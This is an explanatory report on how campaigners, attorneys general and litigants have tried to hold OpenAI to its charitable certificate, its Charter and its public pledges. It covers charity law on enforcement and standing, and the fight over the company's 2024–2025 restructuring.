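# Holding AI developers to their founding charters and public pledges

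## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to its own words?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have made many promises about how they will develop them. Some of these promises are in a company's founding legal documents. Others are in web pages, testimony to legislators, safety policies or agreements with governments. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made an especially large number, because its founders set it up in 2015 as a charity and explained at length why they did not want profit to steer the technology. Former employees, campaign groups, state attorneys general and an estranged co-founder, Elon Musk, have since tried in different ways to make OpenAI keep its promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have made promises too, but none of them began as a charity, which matters a great deal in law.

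### Accountability politics

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named this kind of pressure "accountability politics" in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaign networks. It means pressing a powerful actor to act on policies or principles it has already publicly endorsed. Campaigners can skip the hardest argument, persuading the target that safety or the public good should count, because the target has already agreed that it should. They still have to collect the statement, document the conduct, and show the difference to someone whose opinion or power the target cares about.

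Keck and Sikkink wrote mostly about governments. A company has different people to worry about (customers, staff, investors, regulators), and some of its promises are written into legal documents. Campaigners can therefore sometimes ask an official or a judge to enforce a company's promise, whereas quoting a state's international declaration can usually only embarrass the state.

The open letter Not for Private Gain (April 2025) used OpenAI's own statements to oppose a plan to restructure the company. A coalition of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups sent it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signatories listed the safeguards that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described to the US Senate in May 2023, and explained what the plan would do to each. They then asked what had changed between May 2023 and September 2024 to turn those safeguards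 into obstacles. They also quoted a 2018 remark by Altman about OpenAI's published principles: "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable".

Campaigners can also criticize a developer when a lawyer would have no case. In October 2026 the campaign site OpenAI Report Card graded OpenAI against its agreement with California. On nonprofit control, the campaigners conceded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but marked it down for not meeting the intent.

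The tactic is weak because the developer can usually rewrite the text. It may also lead other developers to promise less. How much either problem matters depends on the kind of text, which for OpenAI takes some history to explain.

### OpenAI from 2015 to the December 2024 plan

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Google's DeepMind led the field at the time, and the founders did not want a company that answered to shareholders to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders announced that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and according to Not for Private Gain they raised $130.5 million in donations.

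In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles. Most of it is general, but one clause, the stop-and-assist commitment, is unusually specific. OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

Donations were not enough to fund OpenAI's work. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general, says that by 2018 the board regarded the rising cost of computing power as a threat to the mission. GPT-3, from 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. In response to the rising cost, the board created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Only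 a minority of directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman, and he was back in charge within days. Five new independent directors joined over the following months. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations later attributed the employees' support to their financial stake in the business. OpenAI called that claim outrageous and said there was no evidence for it. Whatever the employees' motives, the board had an undisputed right to remove its chief executive but could not make the removal last, which matters for any promise that relies on a board to keep it.

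In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would give up control, hold shares, and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Not for Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charity's purpose, but could not put them ahead of that purpose. The coalition suspected that OpenAI wanted the freedom to do so. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October, which left the nonprofit in control of the new PBC.

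### Four kinds of promise

Incorporation documents come first, because a state holds a copy and the organisation exists on their terms. When OpenAI enrolled with California's charity registry, it attached its founders' certificate of incorporation to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate includes the sentence "The corporation is not organized for the private gain of any person."

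Published principles are a developer's own account of how it means to behave. The main example is the OpenAI Charter, which no other party signed. In its best-known line, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. A developer can also publish new principles alongside the old ones. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by five core principles, which it sets out on a page separate from the Charter.

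Commitments to governments range from signed agreements to voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required when the developer made them. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), a memorandum of understanding that both sides signed during OpenAI's restructuring that year, is at the firm end of this range. Its eighth paragraph requires the directors of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation to "consider only the Mission" on questions of safety and security, and bars them from weighing shareholders' financial interests.

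The last kind is everything else a developer tells the public. It includes safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and announcements and speeches, such as OpenAI's assurance in 2019 that "we are committed—legally and personally—to our mission". Some of these statements are quite precise. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing resources to a safety team, and *Not for Private Gain* accused it of breaking that promise. Others give a direction but no amount, such as the pledge reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), from a speech that September. Altman was addressing governments, as he was at the Senate in 2023, but a speech to governments is not an agreement with them, so both belong here and not with the memorandum.

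### The certificate and the Charter

American lawyers often use "charter" to mean a certificate of incorporation, but the OpenAI Charter is a web page published more than two years after OpenAI was founded. Much of the analysis below depends on this difference.

Under the certificate of 8 December 2015, OpenAI's specific purpose was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to release it as open source "when applicable". The certificate does not mention AGI. The fifth article carries the most legal weight. It irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purposes and bars any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. If OpenAI dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government.

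OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". By April 2020, an amended certificate used this wording to state OpenAI's purpose. The certificate is binding, but it does not include the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment.

OpenAI's own lawyers have blurred the distinction between the Charter and the 2015 certificate. In a letter to the official who enforces the certificate in California, they gave the mission "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter", cited the Charter's web page in a footnote, and wrote as though the founders had adopted that mission in 2015. This may have been a slip, and it is a small part of a long letter. But readers who mistake the Charter for the founding document will give too much weight to its stop-and-assist commitment, and reading only the 2015 certificate will lead them to overemphasize its line about open source.

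The certificate can also be amended. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, the directors are also the corporation's only members, so the same few people vote on amendments. But new wording may not free assets that the charity already holds from their original purpose. Not for Private Gain cited a California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), which held that a charity must use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them.

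OpenAI also describes its mission in its annual tax return, a third text that is less important than the other two. The programmer Simon Willison compared the descriptions year by year and found that OpenAI added "safely" in 2022, then in 2024 deleted almost everything except the single sentence about AGI and humanity. Campaigners have emphasized the removal of "safely", which is fair as accountability politics, but changing the tax return does not amend the company's certificate of incorporation.

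### A three-part test

Whether a promise has any legal force comes down to three questions:

1. Does the text create a legal duty?
2. Is someone entitled to enforce it? (Lawyers call this entitlement standing.)
3. What can a court order?

The legal route is unavailable if the answer to either of the first two questions is "no", or if the answer to the third is "nothing useful". The political route is available whatever the answers are.

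Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's for-profit conversion shows that these questions are separate. In a motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing and, separately, that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The third question looked more promising for him. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge had strongly indicated she would block the conversion if his early gifts had created such a trust. The jury settled none of these questions because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

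The first commitment to consider is the certificate's dedication of OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a charitable foundation, Delaware's supreme court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce that duty, although Not for Private Gain warned in a follow-up letter that their authority reaches only the nonprofit's board. Courts also have remedies. Under *Oberly*, a transaction that clearly threatens the charitable purpose is "not legally binding", even if disinterested directors approved it. The nonprofits and labour leaders who petitioned California in April 2025 sought further remedies, including an injunction, a proper valuation of the charity's assets, and the transfer of those assets to charities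 independent of OpenAI. OpenAI answered that the legal claims had no foundation and so neither did the remedies.

The duty's weakness is that it may not require much. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, observed that a mission this broad could presumably cover any number of activities, investments and structures. OpenAI has relied on that breadth, presenting each change of structure as a better way to serve an unchanged mission.

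It is much harder to hold OpenAI to the stop-and-assist commitment. The Charter gives no way to tell which projects are value-aligned or who decides, even though "we commit" sounds like a duty. It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and gives only a "typical" trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise to the world at large, so no contracting partner can complain.

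OpenAI's Charter once had some contractual backing. Frazier quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary, under which the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Investors and employees accepted those terms. The terms would, on a natural reading, have stopped an investor from suing if OpenAI had stood down in favour of a rival, but they gave no outsider a right to demand that it do so.

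The Charter might also help a court interpret the certificate. Frazier writes that case law in both states lets judges consider such outside statements. Not for Private Gain states the rule more narrowly, and probably more accurately: Delaware judges look beyond the text only if it is ambiguous, while California judges will consider outside evidence for any meaning the words can reasonably bear. An attorney general could then argue that ignoring the stop-and-assist commitment betrays the charitable purpose. But this route is indirect, and a judge would eventually have to decide which laboratory deserved OpenAI's help and then supervise that help. It is hard to imagine a court taking that on.

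Both sides of the dispute over restructuring nevertheless quoted the Charter. OpenAI's lawyers cited its line that the organisation "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to explain why it needed investors. Not for Private Gain quoted the stop-and-assist commitment to show that winning the race was never the mission, and asked whether the proposed PBC would recommit to it. The signatories wrote that even if it did, the new company could easily abandon the commitment later without nonprofit control.

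## Who can enforce a charity's purpose in court?

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation binds its directors to a charitable purpose, but very few people, starting with two attorneys general, can go to court to enforce it. How much the attorneys general can do, and who can act if they don't, depends on fairly old charity law.

### Why a charity's assets belong to its purpose

A charity has no owners to hold its directors to account, so charity law relies on the charity's stated purpose, which limits what the directors may do, and on a public official who represents the beneficiaries. In a business, shareholders can vote out or sue directors who squander its money, and if the shareholders are content, nobody else has much reason to complain. A charity's donors have given their money away, its directors may not keep that money, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous to name.

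Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, treats a charity's purpose mainly as a matter of corporate law. A donor gives money outright to the corporation, which may use it only for the purposes in its certificate of incorporation. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also draws on trust law, under which a charity holds the assets it accepts in a charitable trust for its declared purposes. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general, relies on two 1953 cases for this rule, *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* and *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*.

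OpenAI's directors had removed the line about open source from the certificate. The petitioners argued that, under the trust theory, OpenAI therefore could not use its earlier donations, or the technology it had built with them, for the new version of the mission. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached any charitable trust. The open-source point is probably weaker than it sounds, since the original line was heavily qualified. But the same principle would matter a great deal if a charity gave up something central to its purpose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), a commentary on the December 2024 plan, made that more basic objection, arguing that a nonprofit may abandon its purposes only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist here.

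### *Oberly v. Kirby*

Delaware's leading case on the duties of charity directors grew out of a family dispute. Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931. Its certificate required at least three members (the people who elect the directors), but from 1973 his grandson Fred was the only one. In 1984 the grandson secretly made his wife and four children members. His brother and two sisters, who were also directors, found out in 1986 and tried to amend the bylaws to replace the new members with themselves. The new members voted the siblings off the board, and the siblings sued. Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined the case on behalf of the foundation's beneficiaries.

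Oberly also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation swapped 1.1 million shares of Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Most of the foundation's wealth was in Alleghany shares, and federal tax law was about to penalize the foundation for holding so many. All four of the foundation's directors had large personal stakes in Alleghany, so they could have benefited from a price that was bad for the charity.

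Oberly wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost forbids trustees to make deals in which they have a personal interest. Justice Walsh (1991), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby*, refused because the founder had chosen a corporation over a trust, so the more flexible rules of corporate law applied. Under those rules, a deal can stand if independent directors approve it, or if the directors with a conflict prove to a judge that both the price and the bargaining were fair. Walsh added the special duty, which directors of ordinary companies do not owe. An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals, or endangers its assets, is beyond the corporation's powers (*ultra vires*).

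Judges who apply this test will leave most decisions alone, because they may not overturn a charity's decision merely because it was unwise. An attorney general who challenges a decision by disinterested directors would also have to prove the threat, whereas directors with a conflict of interest must prove that they acted fairly.

The attorney general lost on every point. The court found that the market price was fair because the foundation had to sell its Alleghany shares to someone and any other buyer would have wanted a discount. It accepted that Fred had behaved badly towards his siblings, but under his management the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million, and he owed his duty to the foundation, not to them. He had also clearly broken the certificate by serving as the only member for eleven years. Walsh thought a timely suit over this would have succeeded. By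 the time anyone sued, Fred had filled the empty seats, so there was nothing left for a court to order.

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring have relied heavily on this case. Not for Private Gain argued that giving up control over the development of AGI was the palpable threat, and that no sale price could make up for it. The argument fits OpenAI's situation better than the Kirbys'. Their foundation exchanged one block of shares for another and could give away the income from either. Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up control of the technology its purpose concerns in exchange for shares.

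Other parts of the opinion help OpenAI. The siblings relied on a 1966 letter in which Fred's father hoped that the family would keep managing the foundation "down through the generations". Walsh gave the letter no legal weight, because the certificate was clear without it and the father could have amended the certificate if he had wanted to guarantee the family a place. A Delaware judge who found OpenAI's certificate equally clear could also give no legal weight to the OpenAI Charter and Altman's Senate testimony.

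### What the attorneys general can do

Oberly was using a power that Delaware's attorney general has under common law, the rules judges have built up through cases. The office represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The current attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that she disclosed the review in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit.

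An attorney general's silence also has legal consequences in Delaware. Walsh wrote that an attorney general who fails to challenge a transaction in which directors have an interest effectively ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf. On that reasoning, the Statement of No Objection that Jennings issued in October 2025 may make it much harder for anyone to argue later, on the public's behalf, that the OpenAI deal itself was unfair.

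Because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, California's attorney general must first determine whether California law governs its charitable trust. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs how a corporation runs itself. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law covers matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California law covers the charitable trust because OpenAI has always had its headquarters in California and built up its assets there. They cited *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California court recognised a limit to the doctrine when another state has a stronger connection to the dispute. They also cited the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code, section 12580 onwards). Under section 12582.1, the Act applies to out-of-state charitable corporations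 that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes, which seems to include OpenAI.

OpenAI did not concede the point. Its lawyers' letter referred to the "purported inapplicability" of the internal affairs doctrine and otherwise dealt with other matters. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, never had to win the argument in court. OpenAI notified him of its final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and signed the memorandum with him later that month.

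Section 12588 of the Act lets Bonta investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, summon people to give information under oath, and demand their papers, all before any lawsuit. Charities must also notify him of some transactions. The petitioners argued that section 5913 of the Corporations Code required OpenAI to report its 2019 transfer of staff, technology and computing resources to its new for-profit subsidiary.

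The attorney general has ten years to bring a charity case under Government Code section 12596, which also lets him sue people who aid or abet a violation. Under section 12598, he can recover his reasonable legal fees and costs from the defendants. The Act leaves his older common-law powers in place.

Under California's *Corporations Code section 5142*, a court can forbid a breach of charitable trust, correct it, or award damages. Subdivision (b) restricts the court's power to cancel or block contracts, which could matter for a charity whose subsidiary has taken billions of dollars from outside investors. Under section 5223, a judge can remove directors for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and bar them from re-election for a time. Delaware judges can do something similar. Walsh wrote that they have both the power and the duty to remove a "faithless fiduciary" of a charity.

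Campaigners disagreed about which remedy to seek. *Not for Private Gain* called on the attorneys general to preserve the nonprofit's control and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. The petitioners had given up on the board and wanted to move the assets elsewhere, following the model used in the 1990s when nonprofit health organisations became businesses. That remedy protects the value of a charity's assets, but it is poorly suited to a purpose that depends on controlling AGI. A new foundation with a very large endowment could pay for safety research, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

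### Why the public cannot usually sue

If OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, everyone has an interest in its purpose, and hardly anyone has a greater interest than anyone else. Courts have generally left the enforcement of such widely shared interests to a public official. Otherwise, a charity could spend its donations defending itself against lawsuits from strangers, some with conflicting demands.

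One objection to relying on the attorney general is that he may not act. The attorney general himself raised it in *Oberly*, where he argued for a ban on deals in which directors have a personal interest. He told the court that beneficiaries should not have to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh replied that Delaware law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting beneficiaries, and that they would still need him to enforce a ban.

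California has been more willing to let people other than the attorney general sue. Under Section 5142, the charity itself, a member acting in its name, or any officer or director can bring a suit. So can anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets (a right to get property back if some condition fails), and relators, who are private people the attorney general permits to sue in the name of the people of California. All of these plaintiffs except relators must notify the attorney general, who may join the suit. California's courts have also let people with a "special interest" enforce a charitable trust, a rule that Midpage's case summary of *Turner v. Victoria* traces to *San Diego Boy Scouts v. City of Escondido* (1971) and *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987). The interest must be definite as well as special, so caring about the charity's work is not enough.

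### Six people with the same complaint

Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit board votes to sell its power to appoint the PBC's directors, and several of the nonprofit directors who vote for the sale own shares in the PBC. Six people think the sale betrays the nonprofit's charitable purpose and want a judge to stop it.

An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose more easily than anyone else. Delaware's attorney general can sue on behalf of the beneficiaries and make the directors who hold shares prove that the sale was fair. California's attorney general can also sue if he successfully argues that the internal affairs doctrine doesn't bar the suit.

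A director who voted against the sale is the best-placed private plaintiff. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees sued the majority over planned changes to how the college operated. The state's attorney general, who is responsible for charities, had decided that the changes did not warrant legal action and had refused to let the trustees sue in the state's name as relators. The California Supreme Court let them sue anyway.

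Directors sued by a colleague may try to remove her from the board, but in California that does not end her case. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. At the next board election, the four nominated one another and left her out. Two lower courts held that she could not continue the suit because she was no longer a director. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in an opinion by Chief Justice Guerrero, holding that the statutes require a plaintiff to be a director only when she files suit.

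A dissenting OpenAI director who resigns in protest and then sues has therefore probably given up the best claim to standing, but one who sues first keeps it even if later removed from the board. The directors who left after the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 would have faced this choice. The statutes in *Turner* cover California's own nonprofit corporations, and OpenAI would surely argue that they don't apply to a Delaware charity. Even if that argument succeeded, the director would have some recourse. In *Oberly*, Walsh accepted that the ousted siblings had a right to judicial review of how Fred had used his position, but only where it concerned harm to the foundation or its beneficiaries, or a personal benefit to Fred or his family.

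Whether a donor can sue depends on the terms of the gift. Someone who gave OpenAI $1,000 outright has no remaining property interest in the money and no contract to enforce. A donor who attached written conditions, or kept a right to take the gift back, has the kind of interest that section 5142 requires. Most of the argument is about gifts whose conditions, according to the donor, everyone understood but nobody wrote down. Musk's lawsuit raised that problem on a very large scale but did not resolve it.

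A former employee knows more than most donors but has weaker standing. Section 5142 allows officers, but not ordinary staff, to sue, and a former officer would face the same difficulty as a director who has resigned. Shares in the for-profit business do not obviously help, because they give the employee an interest in the business and not in the charity's assets. She can still give evidence to an attorney general, who can demand the documents she remembers seeing. She can also ask a court to accept a brief in someone else's case, though the judge in Musk's lawsuit rejected one from former OpenAI employees because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues.

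Caring about AI safety does not give a campaign group standing to sue on its own. Its best hope in California is to become a relator, a private party that sues in the people's name with the Attorney General's permission. The California Attorney General (2022) described the procedure in a brief supporting Turner. The group sends him a sworn complaint, a sworn statement of facts, and a legal argument for allowing the suit. OpenAI can then explain why he should refuse, and the group can reply. If he agrees, he can still rewrite the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage. The group must tell him about every document it files.

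Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for relator status, and the attorney general refused. OpenAI's lawyers sent the refusal to the federal court the next day in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). PYMNTS reported that the attorney general's office found Musk had not shown a compelling public interest and worried that he might be trying to use OpenAI's charitable resources for his own ends. The office cited the $97 billion bid that a group led by Musk had made for OpenAI that February. According to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it remained a nonprofit. A campaign group with no commercial stake would avoid this objection but would still have to persuade the attorney general that the case was worth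 his staff's time.

The ordinary ChatGPT user has the weakest claim to enforce OpenAI's purpose. She belongs to the class that purpose is supposed to benefit, but so does everyone else, and paying for a subscription does not give her a property interest in the charity. If OpenAI misled her when she subscribed, she may have a consumer-law complaint about her purchase, but not about the nonprofit's control.

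### Do attorneys general have the staff and the will?

Scholars have long doubted that enforcement by attorneys general is enough. In a 1960 *Harvard Law Review* article on charities subtitled "An Unfulfilled State Responsibility", the legal scholar Kenneth Karst argued that a charity's own directors have at least as much interest in protecting its funds as the attorney general. The court in *Holt* quoted him when it let the minority trustees sue. More recently, the American Law Institute warned in its *Restatement* of charity law, a summary that judges often consult, that limited resources may keep attorneys general from pursuing every deserving case. The *Restatement*'s reporters, the scholars who drafted it, supported Turner in her appeal, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Cooley Secures Landmark California Supreme Court Victory Bolstering Whistleblower Safeguards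 for Charities*.

California's attorney general agreed with them. In his brief for Turner, he wrote that there were more than 100,000 registered charities, with assets of over $854 billion, and admitted that his office could not reasonably investigate all the alleged wrongdoing alone. He added that he may not even hear of it, since he lacks a director's close knowledge of how a charity uses its money. Relators save his office little work, because his staff must review each application and then supervise the case.

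OpenAI is not a typical charity, however, and a shortage of staff did not stop either office from examining its restructuring. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and her review lasted more than a year. An office can find money to review one famous transaction, but it is less clear that it can find the people to check every year whether a technically complicated company is putting safety before profit. Most of the evidence is inside the company, and no deadline forces anyone to look.

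An attorney general's office with enough staff may still choose not to act. Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) reported that Musk and his co-plaintiffs accused Delaware of having already "dropped the regulatory ball". They were not neutral, but OpenAI had put a for-profit company at the centre of its work in 2019, and Attorney General Jennings dates her review from 2024. In an interview, *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, the nonprofit law scholar Rose Chan Loui said that if a judge thought an attorney general was holding back for political reasons, the judge could appoint a "special interest party" to protect the public's interest. That would require a case already in court and a judge willing to say that an elected official had failed in her duty.

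## How did campaigners influence OpenAI's restructuring?

Two coalitions with different demands led the public campaign against the December 2024 plan. EyesOnOpenAI, the group of California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders behind the April 2025 petition, asked California's attorney general to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make sure the nonprofit kept control of the business. OpenAI eventually agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, though on weaker terms than Not for Private Gain wanted. It is hard to say how much the campaigners influenced that decision, because two state investigations, a rival's lawsuit and some impatient investors were also putting pressure on OpenAI.

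### Who asked for what

Delaware and California were both looking into OpenAI before either coalition sent its best-known letter. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her state's review in October 2024. In California, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to Attorney General Rob Bonta about OpenAI. Bonta's office then sent the company questions about its restructuring plan and the value of its assets. The Markup (2025) reported that the office wanted a response by 8 January 2025.

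EyesOnOpenAI's members wrote to Bonta on 29 January. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), they asked him to investigate, and to block the restructuring unless OpenAI first valued all its charitable assets properly and reserved them for public benefit.

The campaigners' model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. Under pressure from regulators, Blue Cross then gave more than $3 billion in cash and stock to two new foundations outside its control, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Health Net, another large insurer, set up the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million and 80% of the stock in its new for-profit company. The heads of The California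 Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, which both owed their existence to this remedy, signed the January letter recommending it.

On 9 April the coalition, which by then had about 60 members, filed its petition. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described this as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. The petitioners wanted him to examine OpenAI's accounts and then sue. They asked for a valuation of at least $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk's group had bid for the nonprofit's assets in February, and said that any valuation must include the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that the coalition would accept OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary company, provided that the charity left with its money.

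The petitioners more or less believed that the nonprofit's control was already worthless. Their main evidence was the board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. They argued that a board unable to enforce its own decision could not protect the charity's assets either.

The coalition was less careful with the figures it used in public. It put the assets at up to $157 billion in January and up to $300 billion in April, but those were valuations of the whole company, including investors' share. In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* itself, the coalition complained that the nonprofit would receive no profits for years and at most 2% for the foreseeable future after that. The petitioners could reply that the whole business grew out of charitable assets and that control also has value. Still, the value of the nonprofit's own stake was uncertain, and the headline figures did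 not reflect that uncertainty.

### The argument for keeping control

Ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and several corporate law professors signed Not for Private Gain's letter of 17 April 2025. They based their case on OpenAI's purpose, which under the amended certificate is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2019 interview, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Under the OpenAI Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it.

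If the signatories were right about this, then to justify the plan, OpenAI had to show both that it would help the company compete and that a more competitive OpenAI would make AGI go better for everyone else.

The signatories then argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. A nonprofit that controls a leading AI company can hold back a dangerous model even if the delay costs a great deal of money. If it sold that power, it could not buy comparable influence, because none was for sale. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other good causes.

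They also noticed that the plan apparently paid the nonprofit nothing for giving up control. OpenAI had promised to create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, but those resources would come from exchanging the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares. This objection holds even if control does have a price.

The claim that control is priceless is easier to attack because it assumes the board can use that control. EyesOnOpenAI no longer believed it could, while Not for Private Gain called for repairing the board. Its signatories asked the attorneys general to make sure the board had independent directors, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management. They conceded that the existing safeguards had apparently not stopped management from trying to remove them.

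They listed six safeguards in the existing structure, and updated the list in May after OpenAI revised its plan:

| Safeguard in the existing structure | Under the December 2024 plan | Under the plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Lost | Lost by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Lost | Lost by default |
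| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Reportedly lost | Lost |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default | Lost by default |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Unknown |

All but the last of these match Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He told the senators that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. He said the nonprofit fully controlled the business, its directors had to serve the mission, and its principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". He added that most directors were independent, that "binding legal commitments" capped profits, and that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

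The testimony put OpenAI in an awkward position because Altman had offered these arrangements to lawmakers as reasons to trust the company. OpenAI also could not explain the change just by saying that AI had turned out to be expensive, because its board had known that since 2018 and had designed the 2019 structure in response. It needed to identify something that had changed after May 2023.

The signatories tried to answer OpenAI's likely defences. If OpenAI said that it had to beat other companies, it would need to explain why humanity should want it to win instead of them. The letter listed reasons for doubt, including reports of rushed safety tests and of private lobbying against regulation that OpenAI supported in public. The signatories also expected OpenAI to say that America had to beat China, and replied that it could give its computing power and staff to another American developer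 or to the US government. That answer follows from the Charter, but it is a lot to ask of a company, and the letter did not name a rival that deserved the help.

### The reversal of May 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and its caps on profit would end. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

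EyesOnOpenAI did not treat this as a victory. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* quoted the foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, who said that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests". But OpenAI's decision weakened his case, because the Blue Cross precedent was about charities separating from their businesses, and OpenAI could now say that its charity was not doing this.

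Not for Private Gain called the new plan a possible step in the right direction. In a follow-up letter to both attorneys general that month, the coalition argued that "control" could mean much less in a public benefit corporation (PBC) than in OpenAI's existing company. The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the existing company, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. A controlling shareholder in a PBC can elect directors and vote on major transactions, but the directors run the company.

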